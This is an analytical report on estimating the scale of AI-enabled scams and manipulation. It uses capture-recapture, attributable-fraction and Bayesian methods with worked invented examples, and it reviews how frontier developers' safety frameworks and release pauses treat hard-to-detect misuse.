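*Estimating The Number Of Ransomware Attacks* (2025) applies the method to ransomware, an online crime in which attackers lock a victim's data until the victim pays. The researchers compared three lists of attacks on Dutch companies from 2019 to 2022: police reports, the files of a firm that helps victims recover, and "leak pages" where attackers publish the data of victims who refuse to pay. They matched entries by company name and size and found 477 different attacks.

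The data for large companies show why two lists weren't enough. The police had 48 attacks and the recovery firm had 11, with 10 on both. The two-list formula gives 53 attacks in total, fewer than the 57 that the three lists actually contain. Companies that hire help evidently tend to call the police too. The researchers' model allowed for that link and produced these estimates:

| Company size | Attacks on the lists | Estimated attacks on no list | 95% range |
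|---|---|---|---|
| Large (251+ staff) | 57 | 81 | 55–123 |
| Medium (51–250) | 88 | 131 | 98–190 |
| Small (1–50) | 332 | 2,373 | 1,273–7,057 |

The researchers have good reason to consider the estimate for small companies unreliable. Only 12 of the 332 small companies appeared on more than one list. Allowing for one more link, between police reports and leak pages, raised the estimate for small companies from 2,373 to 11,978 and the estimate for large companies from 81 to 169. Two standard criteria for choosing a model lead to different conclusions about whether to include that link. It is somewhat reassuring that the estimates for the other two groups returned to about 81 and 130 when the researchers left out the small companies.

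They also compared their results with a national survey of businesses and found close agreement, but that seems too generous. Their range of 2.1–4.7% for large companies covers four years of unlisted attacks, while the survey's 4.0% and 2.3% are annual rates. Per year, the survey found about two and a half times as many attacks on large companies and three times as many on medium ones. The survey's figures may be higher because it counted failed and indirect attacks, but capture-recapture would also produce too low a figure if some companies tell nobody about an attack.

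### Why AI-enabled scams are harder to match

Company names made the Dutch lists easy to match. A tipline may hold only a phone number, or a code that replaces it, while a bank holds a name and an account. Privacy law may also stop the two from comparing records. Missed matches inflate the estimate. If analysts found only 20 of the 30 people on both lists, they would estimate 6,000 victims instead of 4,000. Seber, Huakau and Simmons (2000), in *Capture–Recapture, Epidemiology, and List Mismatches*, adapted a correction that biologists use when animals lose their tags.

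Matching lists of cases by scammer avoids the need for victims' names. *Increasing the Efficiency of Cryptoasset Investigations by Connecting the Cases* (2023) linked fraud cases through the cryptocurrency addresses that received the money, and joined 32 separate sextortion cases into one cluster. Matching two lists this way could give an estimate of the number of scam operations, but not the number of victims.

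The estimate can also be too low if organisations miss the same AI-enabled cases. Suppose that all 4,000 scams in the first example used AI, and that each organisation recognises the AI use in half of its cases. If their mistakes are unrelated, the lists shrink to 200 and 150 and the overlap to seven or eight, which still implies about 4,000 scams. But if both recognise only the same half, because those fakes are crude, the overlap is 15 and the estimate is 2,000, which covers only the AI scams that people can spot.

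A messaging company could make an estimate from a single list of reports, because users sometimes report the same account more than once. Pihur (2022) developed such a method for Snapchat in *A Stochastic Model for Estimating the Number of Offenders and Targets*. It uses the numbers of accounts reported once, twice and so on to estimate how many offending accounts nobody reported. If an offender had forty targets and each had a 2% chance of reporting him, there would be a 45% chance that none did.

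The method depends on how targets are distributed among offenders. Pihur assumes a power law, in which most offenders have few targets and a handful have very many. The published tests used simulated data that followed this law, so they show only that the calculation works if the assumption is right. It may not be right for scammers, who may all have similar quotas and therefore similar numbers of targets. The method also uses one average reporting rate for everyone, although persuasive scammers would attract fewer reports per target.

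### What share of the harm is due to AI?

Even a perfect count of AI-enabled scams wouldn't measure uplift, because some of them would have succeeded without AI. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate the share of lung disease due to smoking, which they call the attributable fraction.

Suppose that an operation without AI does one unit of harm, that a share *p* of operations use AI, and that AI multiplies the harm those operations do by *R*. The average harm per operation is then

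(1 − *p*) + *pR* = 1 + *p*(*R* − 1)

Without AI, the average would be 1. The excess is therefore *p*(*R* − 1), and its share of the total is

share of harm due to AI = *p*(*R* − 1) / (1 + *p*(*R* − 1))

If a fifth of operations use AI and it triples their harm, the share is 0.4/1.4, or about 29%. Other values give:

| | *R* = 1.1 | *R* = 1.5 | *R* = 2 | *R* = 3 | *R* = 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
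| *p* = 5% | 0.5% | 2% | 5% | 9% | 15% |
| *p* = 20% | 2% | 9% | 17% | 29% | 41% |
| *p* = 50% | 5% | 20% | 33% | 50% | 64% |
| *p* = 80% | 7% | 29% | 44% | 62% | 74% |

Doubling *p* has the same effect as doubling *R* − 1, so the less certain of the two adds more uncertainty to the estimate. For most scams that is *R*. Chainalysis's comparison would put it at 4.5, while the trials of AI-written messages are compatible with anything from a loss to a doubling, depending on what the scammer would otherwise have sent. At *p* = 50%, raising *R* from 1.1 to 4.5 raises AI's share of the harm from 5% to 64%. In scam centres, where workers describe using chatbots every day, *p* may already be close to 1, so measuring it more precisely would hardly improve the estimate.

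*R* has to measure the effect of AI itself, not the difference between operations that use it and operations that don't. In the earlier invented example of large and small gangs, the 9% of gangs that bought AI tools earned 4.4 times as much as the rest. Putting those numbers into the formula would attribute nearly a quarter of the harm to AI, although the tools caused none of it.

The formula also assumes that AI does not change the number of operations. Suppose that 20 of 100 operations use AI with *R* = 3, but five of those 20 would never have started without it. All the harm from those five counts as uplift, so AI's share of total harm rises from 29% to 32%.

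### Bounds, and what they depend on

When analysts can't defend a single value for an input, they can calculate the result for the lowest and highest plausible values. The FTC (2025) did this for American fraud losses in 2024. Victims who lost $10,000 or more reported losing $11.8 billion. If those reports covered only 6.7% of such losses, the true amount was about $176 billion, and if they covered all of them, it was $11.8 billion. Smaller losses add about $20 billion in either case. The total is therefore between $31.3 billion and $195.9 billion, and almost the whole gap comes from not knowing the reporting rate for large losses. The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* gives only the top of the range.

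*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar approach for harms from AI. The analyst takes a minimum from incident databases and a best guess from partial sources, then gives each guess an uncertainty factor *u*. The 95% range runs from the guess divided by *u* to the guess multiplied by *u*. The analyst then uses a computer to draw many random values from these ranges and see how the result varies. If experts' plausible range for a quantity spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst should decline to estimate it.

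The framework compares two periods to determine whether a harm is growing faster than people's exposure to it. Mengesha and colleagues tried it on deepfake scams but could not classify the trend. They explain that nobody knows how many people were exposed, because attackers don't disclose their attacks and failed attacks go unreported. Their minimum estimate would also be less useful for measuring uplift, because uplift can be zero even in a confirmed case.

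### One invented estimate from start to finish

Bayesian synthesis goes further than bounds by giving some values in a range more weight than others. It starts with a prior, which states how plausible each possible answer is before the new evidence, and updates it:

plausibility of an answer after the evidence ∝ prior plausibility × probability of the evidence if that answer were true

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". With several sources, the analyst multiplies in one probability per source, which accounts for both chance and that source's bias.

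Suppose a country wants to know how much AI added to its losses from romance scams last year. Its analysts have the tipline and bank lists from the first example, a small confidential survey for estimating how many victims the lists miss, bank records of losses, and rough evidence on *p* and *R*. They have already corrected the evidence on *p* for detector errors.

| Input | Best guess | *u* | 95% range |
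|---|---|---|---|
| Victims, from capture-recapture | 4,000 | 1.4 | 2,900–5,600 |
| True victims for each one estimated | 2 | 2 | 1–4 |
| Average loss | £5,000 | 1.5 | £3,300–£7,500 |
| Share of losses due to AI | 20% | 2.5 | 8–50% |

The 20% comes from *p* = 50% and *R* = 1.5. Multiplying the best guesses gives 8,000 victims, £40 million in losses and £8 million of uplift.

If every input were at the bottom of its range, the uplift would be £0.8 million, and if every input were at the top, £84 million. But four independent errors are unlikely to all point the same way. If each input follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, their uncertainty factors combine as

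ln *u* = √((ln *u*₁)² + (ln *u*₂)² + (ln *u*₃)² + (ln *u*₄)²)

This gives a *u* of 3.5, and a 95% range of £2.3 million to £28 million.

Then the police seize computers from several scam centres. Researchers compare workers' takings before and after they got a chatbot with those of similar workers who didn't have one yet. The result puts AI's share of losses at 15%, with a *u* of 1.4 that allows for the raided centres being untypical. The analysts average this with their earlier 20% on the logarithmic scale, weighting each figure by 1/(ln *u*)². The new evidence gets 88% of the weight, and the combined share is 15.5%. The table compares this with two other measurements that the country could have paid for instead:

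| Measurement added | Best guess | 95% range | Top ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £8.0 million | £2.3–28 million | 12.5 |
| Exact average loss | £8.0 million | £2.4–26 million | 11.0 |
| Missing victims, to within a factor of 1.2 | £8.0 million | £2.7–23 million | 8.5 |
| Effect of AI, from seized computers | £6.2 million | £2.5–16 million | 6.4 |

Data from the seized computers halves the ratio between the top and bottom of the range, while perfect bank records would barely change it. A country that can fund only one study should therefore use it to measure the effect of AI, even though average losses are much easier to measure.

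### Does combining biased sources create false precision?

Critics object that a synthesis can turn several poor figures into one that looks good, and this does happen when the sources share a bias. Suppose AI was involved in 40% of scams, but victims rarely recognise it, so five surveys each find 12%, give or take 6 points. Averaging them narrows the margin to 2.7 points but leaves the estimate at 12%, which makes the analyst more confident in a wrong figure.

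Real syntheses run into related problems. *Estimating the Population Size of People Who Inject Drugs*, a study of three Zambian cities, combined two methods into a "consensus" estimate. In Livingstone, one method gave 360 people (range 290 to 530), but the consensus was 1,200 (range 900 to 1,900). The ranges don't overlap, so at least one must have left out a large source of error. *Estimated hepatitis C prevalence and key population sizes in San Francisco* dealt with the problem by excluding two estimates, because its weighting is sensitive to bias. Excluding estimates is sensible when analysts know which ones are biased.

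One published estimate of AI fraud looks more precise than its assumptions justify. *The Scam Economy* (Consumer Federation of America, 2026) multiplies the $893 million in losses that the FBI tagged as AI-related by 7.1, because a 2017 survey found that about 14% of fraud victims report to law enforcement. The result is an "estimated $6.3B in true costs". This assumes that victims of AI scams report at the average rate and always know when AI was involved. The total would be about $32 billion if they recognised AI in only one case in five, or about $3 billion if half the tags were wrong.

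The main reply to the critics is that other people can check an assumption once it is written down. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but argue that publishing them lets experts pinpoint where they disagree. In the invented case, a critic who thinks that the lists miss far more people can replace the 2 with a 5, and the £8 million becomes £20 million. Syunyaev and Humphreys (2025), in *Hidden populations*, try to measure bias by pooling eight studies of human trafficking in one Bayesian model and assessing how far the results of different methods systematically diverge. This can show that one method gives higher estimates than another, but it can't detect a bias that all the methods share.

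The strength of the reply therefore depends on which checks are carried out. For victims who report nowhere, the best check starts from the fraudster's records instead of the victims' complaints. The FTC's reporting rates come from a study of this kind, which counted how many of the customers named in nine FTC fraud cases had complained. The rate was 2.0% in cases with average losses under $1,000 and 6.7% in cases with higher average losses. No case had an average loss of $10,000 or more, so the study could not test the reporting rate for losses of that size, which affects the FTC's total most. Investigators could test that rate by taking the people who paid, as listed in a ledger seized from a romance-scam centre, and checking how many had complained to police or banks.

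## How should misuse risk estimates treat what cannot be seen?

An AI developer can use evidence of real-world misuse at three points. Before release, the evidence helps the developer decide which threats to test for and judge how serious they are. Mai and colleagues chose romance scams, executive impersonation and identity theft partly because British data showed them to be common and costly. When the developer sets safeguards, frequent misuse is a reason to make them stricter. After release, monitoring can show that the earlier assessment was wrong.

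At each point the developer also has to interpret missing evidence. If few scammers turn up in the logs, there may be few scammers, or the developer may be missing most of them. The developer has reason to relax a filter in the first case and to tighten it in the second.

### How current frameworks treat deception

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy for testing models for severe risks and deciding what safeguards they need. The first version, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside risks such as cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed persuasion. OpenAI now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. It handles persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

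*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, by thezvi, quotes and rejects OpenAI's reasons for leaving out persuasion, which were that it doesn't fit the criteria and that many of the problems need solutions across society. The second reason has some force, since a developer can't control who spreads a message. But the criteria require a risk to be measurable, and even a large harm in private channels can fail that test because nobody can see it.

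On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the 2025 version of the framework. Two weeks earlier, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had promised to revise the framework, but the changes it described concerned cybersecurity, alignment and monitoring, not persuasion.

Manipulation reappears in a separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the EU. The framework lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four systemic risks. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of the other three, but says it is still in the early stages of developing an approach to this one. It expects monitoring after release to work better than testing before release for many manipulation risks, including influence operations.

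The EU requirement comes from the code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but developers can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It covers the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, when aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. Signatories have to assess this risk, including how likely and how severe the harm is. OpenAI says it endorsed the code, but its own framework does not fully cover this requirement.

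Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now in version 3.1, comes closest to a threshold. A model reaches the harmful manipulation level, which the company calls exploratory, if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, leading to additional harm on a severe scale compared with a world without generative AI. To help assess this, Google DeepMind (2026) has developed a test that measures people's attitudes, randomly assigns them to a group without AI or to one of two groups with it, and then measures their attitudes again, along with their behaviour.

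| Document | Status of manipulation | Threshold | Use of real-world evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Outside the framework | None | Misuse investigations |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Included, exploratory | None yet | Mainly monitoring after release |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Included, exploratory | One level | Past incidents affect safeguards; monitoring updates the assessment |
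| EU code of practice | Signatories must assess it | Signatories define their own | Part of the risk analysis, before and after release |

Carol's case fits none of these documents well. Google DeepMind's level concerns changes that happen "over the course of interactions with the model", but Carol talks to a man who copies the model's text. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes $1 billion of losses from a single incident. Scams can cost far more than that in a year without any single scam coming near that amount.

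### When a lack of incidents loosens a safeguard

Google DeepMind lists the "historical incidence and severity of related events" among the factors in judging whether a model is safe enough to release. If the data suggest that people rarely attempt a kind of misuse, safeguards against it "would not have to be so strong". That is sensible when the data are good, but misuse in channels that nobody can inspect could look rare because it is well hidden, and safeguards against it could be weakened as a result.

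OpenAI describes a more cautious rule, under which it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a capability threshold because it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. In August 2026 it decided that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities and added monitoring. By 1 September it had enough evidence to conclude that Astra did reach that level. The rule does not yet apply to manipulation, because OpenAI has set no threshold for it.

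Both companies also make these judgments themselves. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the framework's latest update, finds the update an improvement but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

### Few confirmed cases: little harm or little visibility?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers the use of AI in scams well documented, despite the shortage of systematic data. It finds that AI-written content can change beliefs as effectively as human-written content in experiments. It also finds that real-world use of AI for influence is documented but not yet widespread, though this finding can describe only the use that somebody has noticed.

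One side of the debate argues, with good support, that the small number of confirmed high-impact cases is evidence that the harm is low. Journalists, researchers and companies have been looking for such cases for years, and a dramatic one would make news. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of fact-checked misinformation in the 2024 elections. Many of the influence operations that developers have exposed reached almost nobody, and free AI-generated text doesn't give an operation an audience.

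The other side replies that the cases occur where nobody can look. Fact-checkers may catch only the poor fakes, and victims may not know that AI was involved. Mai and colleagues argue more generally that crimes designed to evade detection are inherently difficult to measure.

The two sides disagree mostly about one number, the chance of detection. If investigators know of *k* cases and each case had a probability *d* of coming to light, then

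estimated total = *k* / *d*

Ten known cases imply about 20 in all if *d* is 50%, but 1,000 if *d* is 1%. Chance alone would give the second estimate a range of roughly 500 to 1,800. Uncertainty about *d* matters much more, because lowering it from 50% to 1% raises the estimate fiftyfold.

The same reasoning shows how much can be learned from finding nothing. Suppose that an analyst considers it equally likely that a country had one high-impact case last year or 20. Nobody has found any. If there were *N* cases, the probability of finding none would be (1 − *d*)ᴺ, so the analyst can update the initial 50% as follows:

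| Chance of detecting each case | Chance of finding none if there was 1 | Chance of finding none if there were 20 | Updated chance that there were 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.0001% | 0.0002% |
| 10% | 90% | 12% | 12% |
| 1% | 99% | 82% | 45% |

Finding no cases practically rules out 20 cases if detection is good, but barely changes the analyst's estimate if the chance of detection is 1%. It never raises the probability of 20 cases above the original 50%, so people who suspect hidden harm can't count it as evidence for their view. They need other evidence, such as trials, seized computers or the testimony of scam workers.

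The chance of detection also differs greatly between harms. A fake recording that changed the course of a national election would have a large audience, and the candidate it damaged would have a strong reason to expose it. Investigators would probably notice most such recordings, though they might never prove the effect on the vote. The absence of confirmed cases is therefore fairly good evidence that such recordings are rare.

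For a scam like Carol's, the victim has to report the crime and also recognise that AI was involved. Gallup's survey put reporting to federal authorities at 13%. If victims recognised AI in one case in five, the chance of both would be

0.13 × 0.2 = 2.6%

and ten known cases would imply about 385. This assumes that recognising AI doesn't make people more likely to report, which may be wrong.

Private channels often hide how a scam worked, but victims know that their money is gone, and many will report the loss in a survey. Losses from AI-enabled scams can't exceed total fraud losses, which Gallup estimated at $68 billion for American adults in 2025. Surveys can't set a similar limit for political deception, because people who changed their minds over a false rumour have no loss to report.

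The low-harm view is therefore strongest for spectacular public fakes and weakest for large numbers of private scams, where a short list of confirmed AI cases gives very little information about the total.

### What a quantitative model measures and what experts supply

Without a reliable count, analysts can build an estimate from the causes of harm. Murray and colleagues did this for cyberattacks, using the formula described earlier. They built nine models of different attacks, each in roughly four steps:

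1. Divide the attack into stages, using a public catalogue of hackers' techniques called MITRE ATT&CK.
2. Take an AI system's scores on two hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench.
3. Ask experts how a system with those scores would change the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, their chance of success and the damage.
4. Draw many random values from the experts' ranges and calculate the harm each time, which gives a range for the total.

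The final figures depend heavily on the effects in the third step, which are judgments, unlike the measured test scores. Some of these judgments came from a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates, see the group's answers and then revise their own. Others came from language models simulating experts. Agreement between the two would only weakly confirm the estimates, because the models were trained on much of the same published material that human experts read.

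In the models, AI made attacks faster and more effective and gave attackers access to more targets. This result is a reasoned forecast, not an observation of real attacks.

A similar model for romance scams could start with the grades from Mai and colleagues' tests, though even those involve some judgment. GPT-4.1 graded the answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, its agreement with human experts on actionability was 0.72, compared with 0.85 between the humans. It would be harder to estimate how many more victims there would be if a model's answers improved from grade 3 to grade 4. There are no published data on this, so experts would have to guess.

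They would also have to estimate what the test misses, such as the labour that a model saves an experienced scammer.

### Writing an estimate that others can check

"AI romance scams cost the country £8 million" sounds clear, but a reader can't tell what it covers or how much of it anyone observed. An estimate should state at least five things: the channel, the denominator, the period, the detection rate and the counterfactual. For the invented country in the previous section, it could read:

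> Romance scams that moved to encrypted chats took about £40 million from 8,000 adults last year. Tipline and bank records contained 670 of these victims, or about 8%; the rest are inferred. AI added about £8 million to the losses (95% range £2.3–28 million), compared with what the same networks would have taken using scripts, ordinary translation software and human labour.

Here the denominator is all losses to such scams, so AI's share is 20%. The 8% is the share of victims the records captured. How often anyone recognised AI needs a separate figure. The author should also say whether each rate is a measurement, a judgment or an assumption made for the calculation.

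Applying the same standard to figures from earlier sections reveals what each one lacks:

| Figure | Channel | Denominator | Period | Detection rate | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2% tagged as AI-related (FBI) | Any | Complaints to IC3 | 2025 | Unknown | None |
| 14% written by AI (Barracuda) | Email | Business email compromise messages it caught | April 2025 | False alarms checked on old emails; share of all such emails caught unknown | None |
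| At most 0.55% AI-made (Garimella) | Donated WhatsApp groups | Viral items checked by hand | August–October 2023 | Unknown | None |
| 2.4 times as many articles (Wack and colleagues) | Public website | The site's earlier daily output | April–November 2023 | Not needed, since the site was public | The site before it used AI |

The first three figures measure prevalence, so they don't need a counterfactual unless someone uses them as estimates of uplift. Omitting the detection rate is more serious, because readers may assume it is close to 100%.

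The counterfactual also needs precise wording. Google DeepMind defines its manipulation level against a baseline without generative AI, but when deciding whether safeguards are adequate, it also considers what other public models can already do. Both comparisons are reasonable, but they can give very different results for the same model, so an estimate described only as "compared with no release" is ambiguous.

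Outsiders often cannot check a developer's detection rate because the evidence is in private logs. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose giving independent auditors secure access to such information, with deliberate misuse as one of the four kinds of risk they would cover. The auditors could check whether a company found what it says it found and whether it looked where misuse was likely. This would make one part of the estimate more trustworthy, though it would not reveal what happens on WhatsApp or on a scammer's own computer.

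Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to specify the conditions under which they hold, and to expire when those conditions change. Misuse estimates should do the same, because a detection rate measured before a messaging service introduced encryption, or before a new video generator came out, may be badly wrong a month later.

### The cost of being wrong in either direction

If a developer overestimates misuse, honest users suffer. Someone who wants help translating a letter to a partner abroad may be refused because the request looks like a romance scam. In the earlier example, a classifier flagged 28 innocent conversations for each scam conversation it caught, so a filter that blocked every flagged conversation would mostly block innocent ones. The filter could also drive scammers to unmonitored open-weight models.

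If a developer underestimates misuse, more people lose their savings. The developer can't recall an open-weight model after release. With a hosted model, it can correct the mistake by tightening a filter or withdrawing the model, but only if it notices the misuse, so a low detection rate makes a hosted release much less reversible than it seems.

Anthropic faced a decision of this kind in November 2026. Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models. The pause was meant to let safety and security measures keep up with development, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

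Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company could extend the delay if safety progress by January is unsatisfactory. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that no specific incident prompted the delay. The company also moved more than 100 technical staff from other work to safety-related projects.

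A simple calculation shows how a developer can justify waiting without being sure that the harm is large. Suppose that delaying a release costs the public £3 million in lost benefits. It would prevent £20 million of harm if hidden misuse is common and £1 million if it is rare. If *p* is the probability that misuse is common, waiting is worthwhile when

20*p* + 1(1 − *p*) > 3

or when *p* is above about 11%. An analyst who had found no cases with a 1% chance of detecting each one would still put *p* at 45% in the earlier example, and should wait. With a 50% chance of detection, *p* would be close to zero and the analyst should release the model. If the delay cost £15 million instead, waiting would make sense only if *p* were above 74%.

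The width of a range matters too. In the invented country, the best guess for AI's uplift was £8 million, but the range stretched much further above that figure than below it, so the average over all the possibilities is about £9.8 million. This average is the number to compare with the cost of a safeguard. A developer who uses only the best guess will spend too little on prevention, even if the guess is sound.

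These calculations need an estimate of the harm that a delay would prevent, which may be much less than the total harm. Mark's operator can already write good English with existing models, so holding back a better one would probably make little difference to Carol. A delay could matter much more for misuse that current models can't support. Amodei's examples are cyberattacks and biological weapons.

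Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. Amodei considers a general halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead and partly because of AI's benefits. They disagree mainly about the risk of losing control of very capable systems, so better data on scams would not resolve the dispute.

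A pause also prevents the developer and others from learning how people would misuse the model, because nobody can use it. Releasing it first to a small group of vetted companies would provide some evidence, but the group would probably include few romance scammers. Finding little misuse in that trial would therefore be weak evidence about what would happen after a general release. The developer could learn more by running the test with imitation scams described earlier during the trial, which would give it a detection rate before general release.
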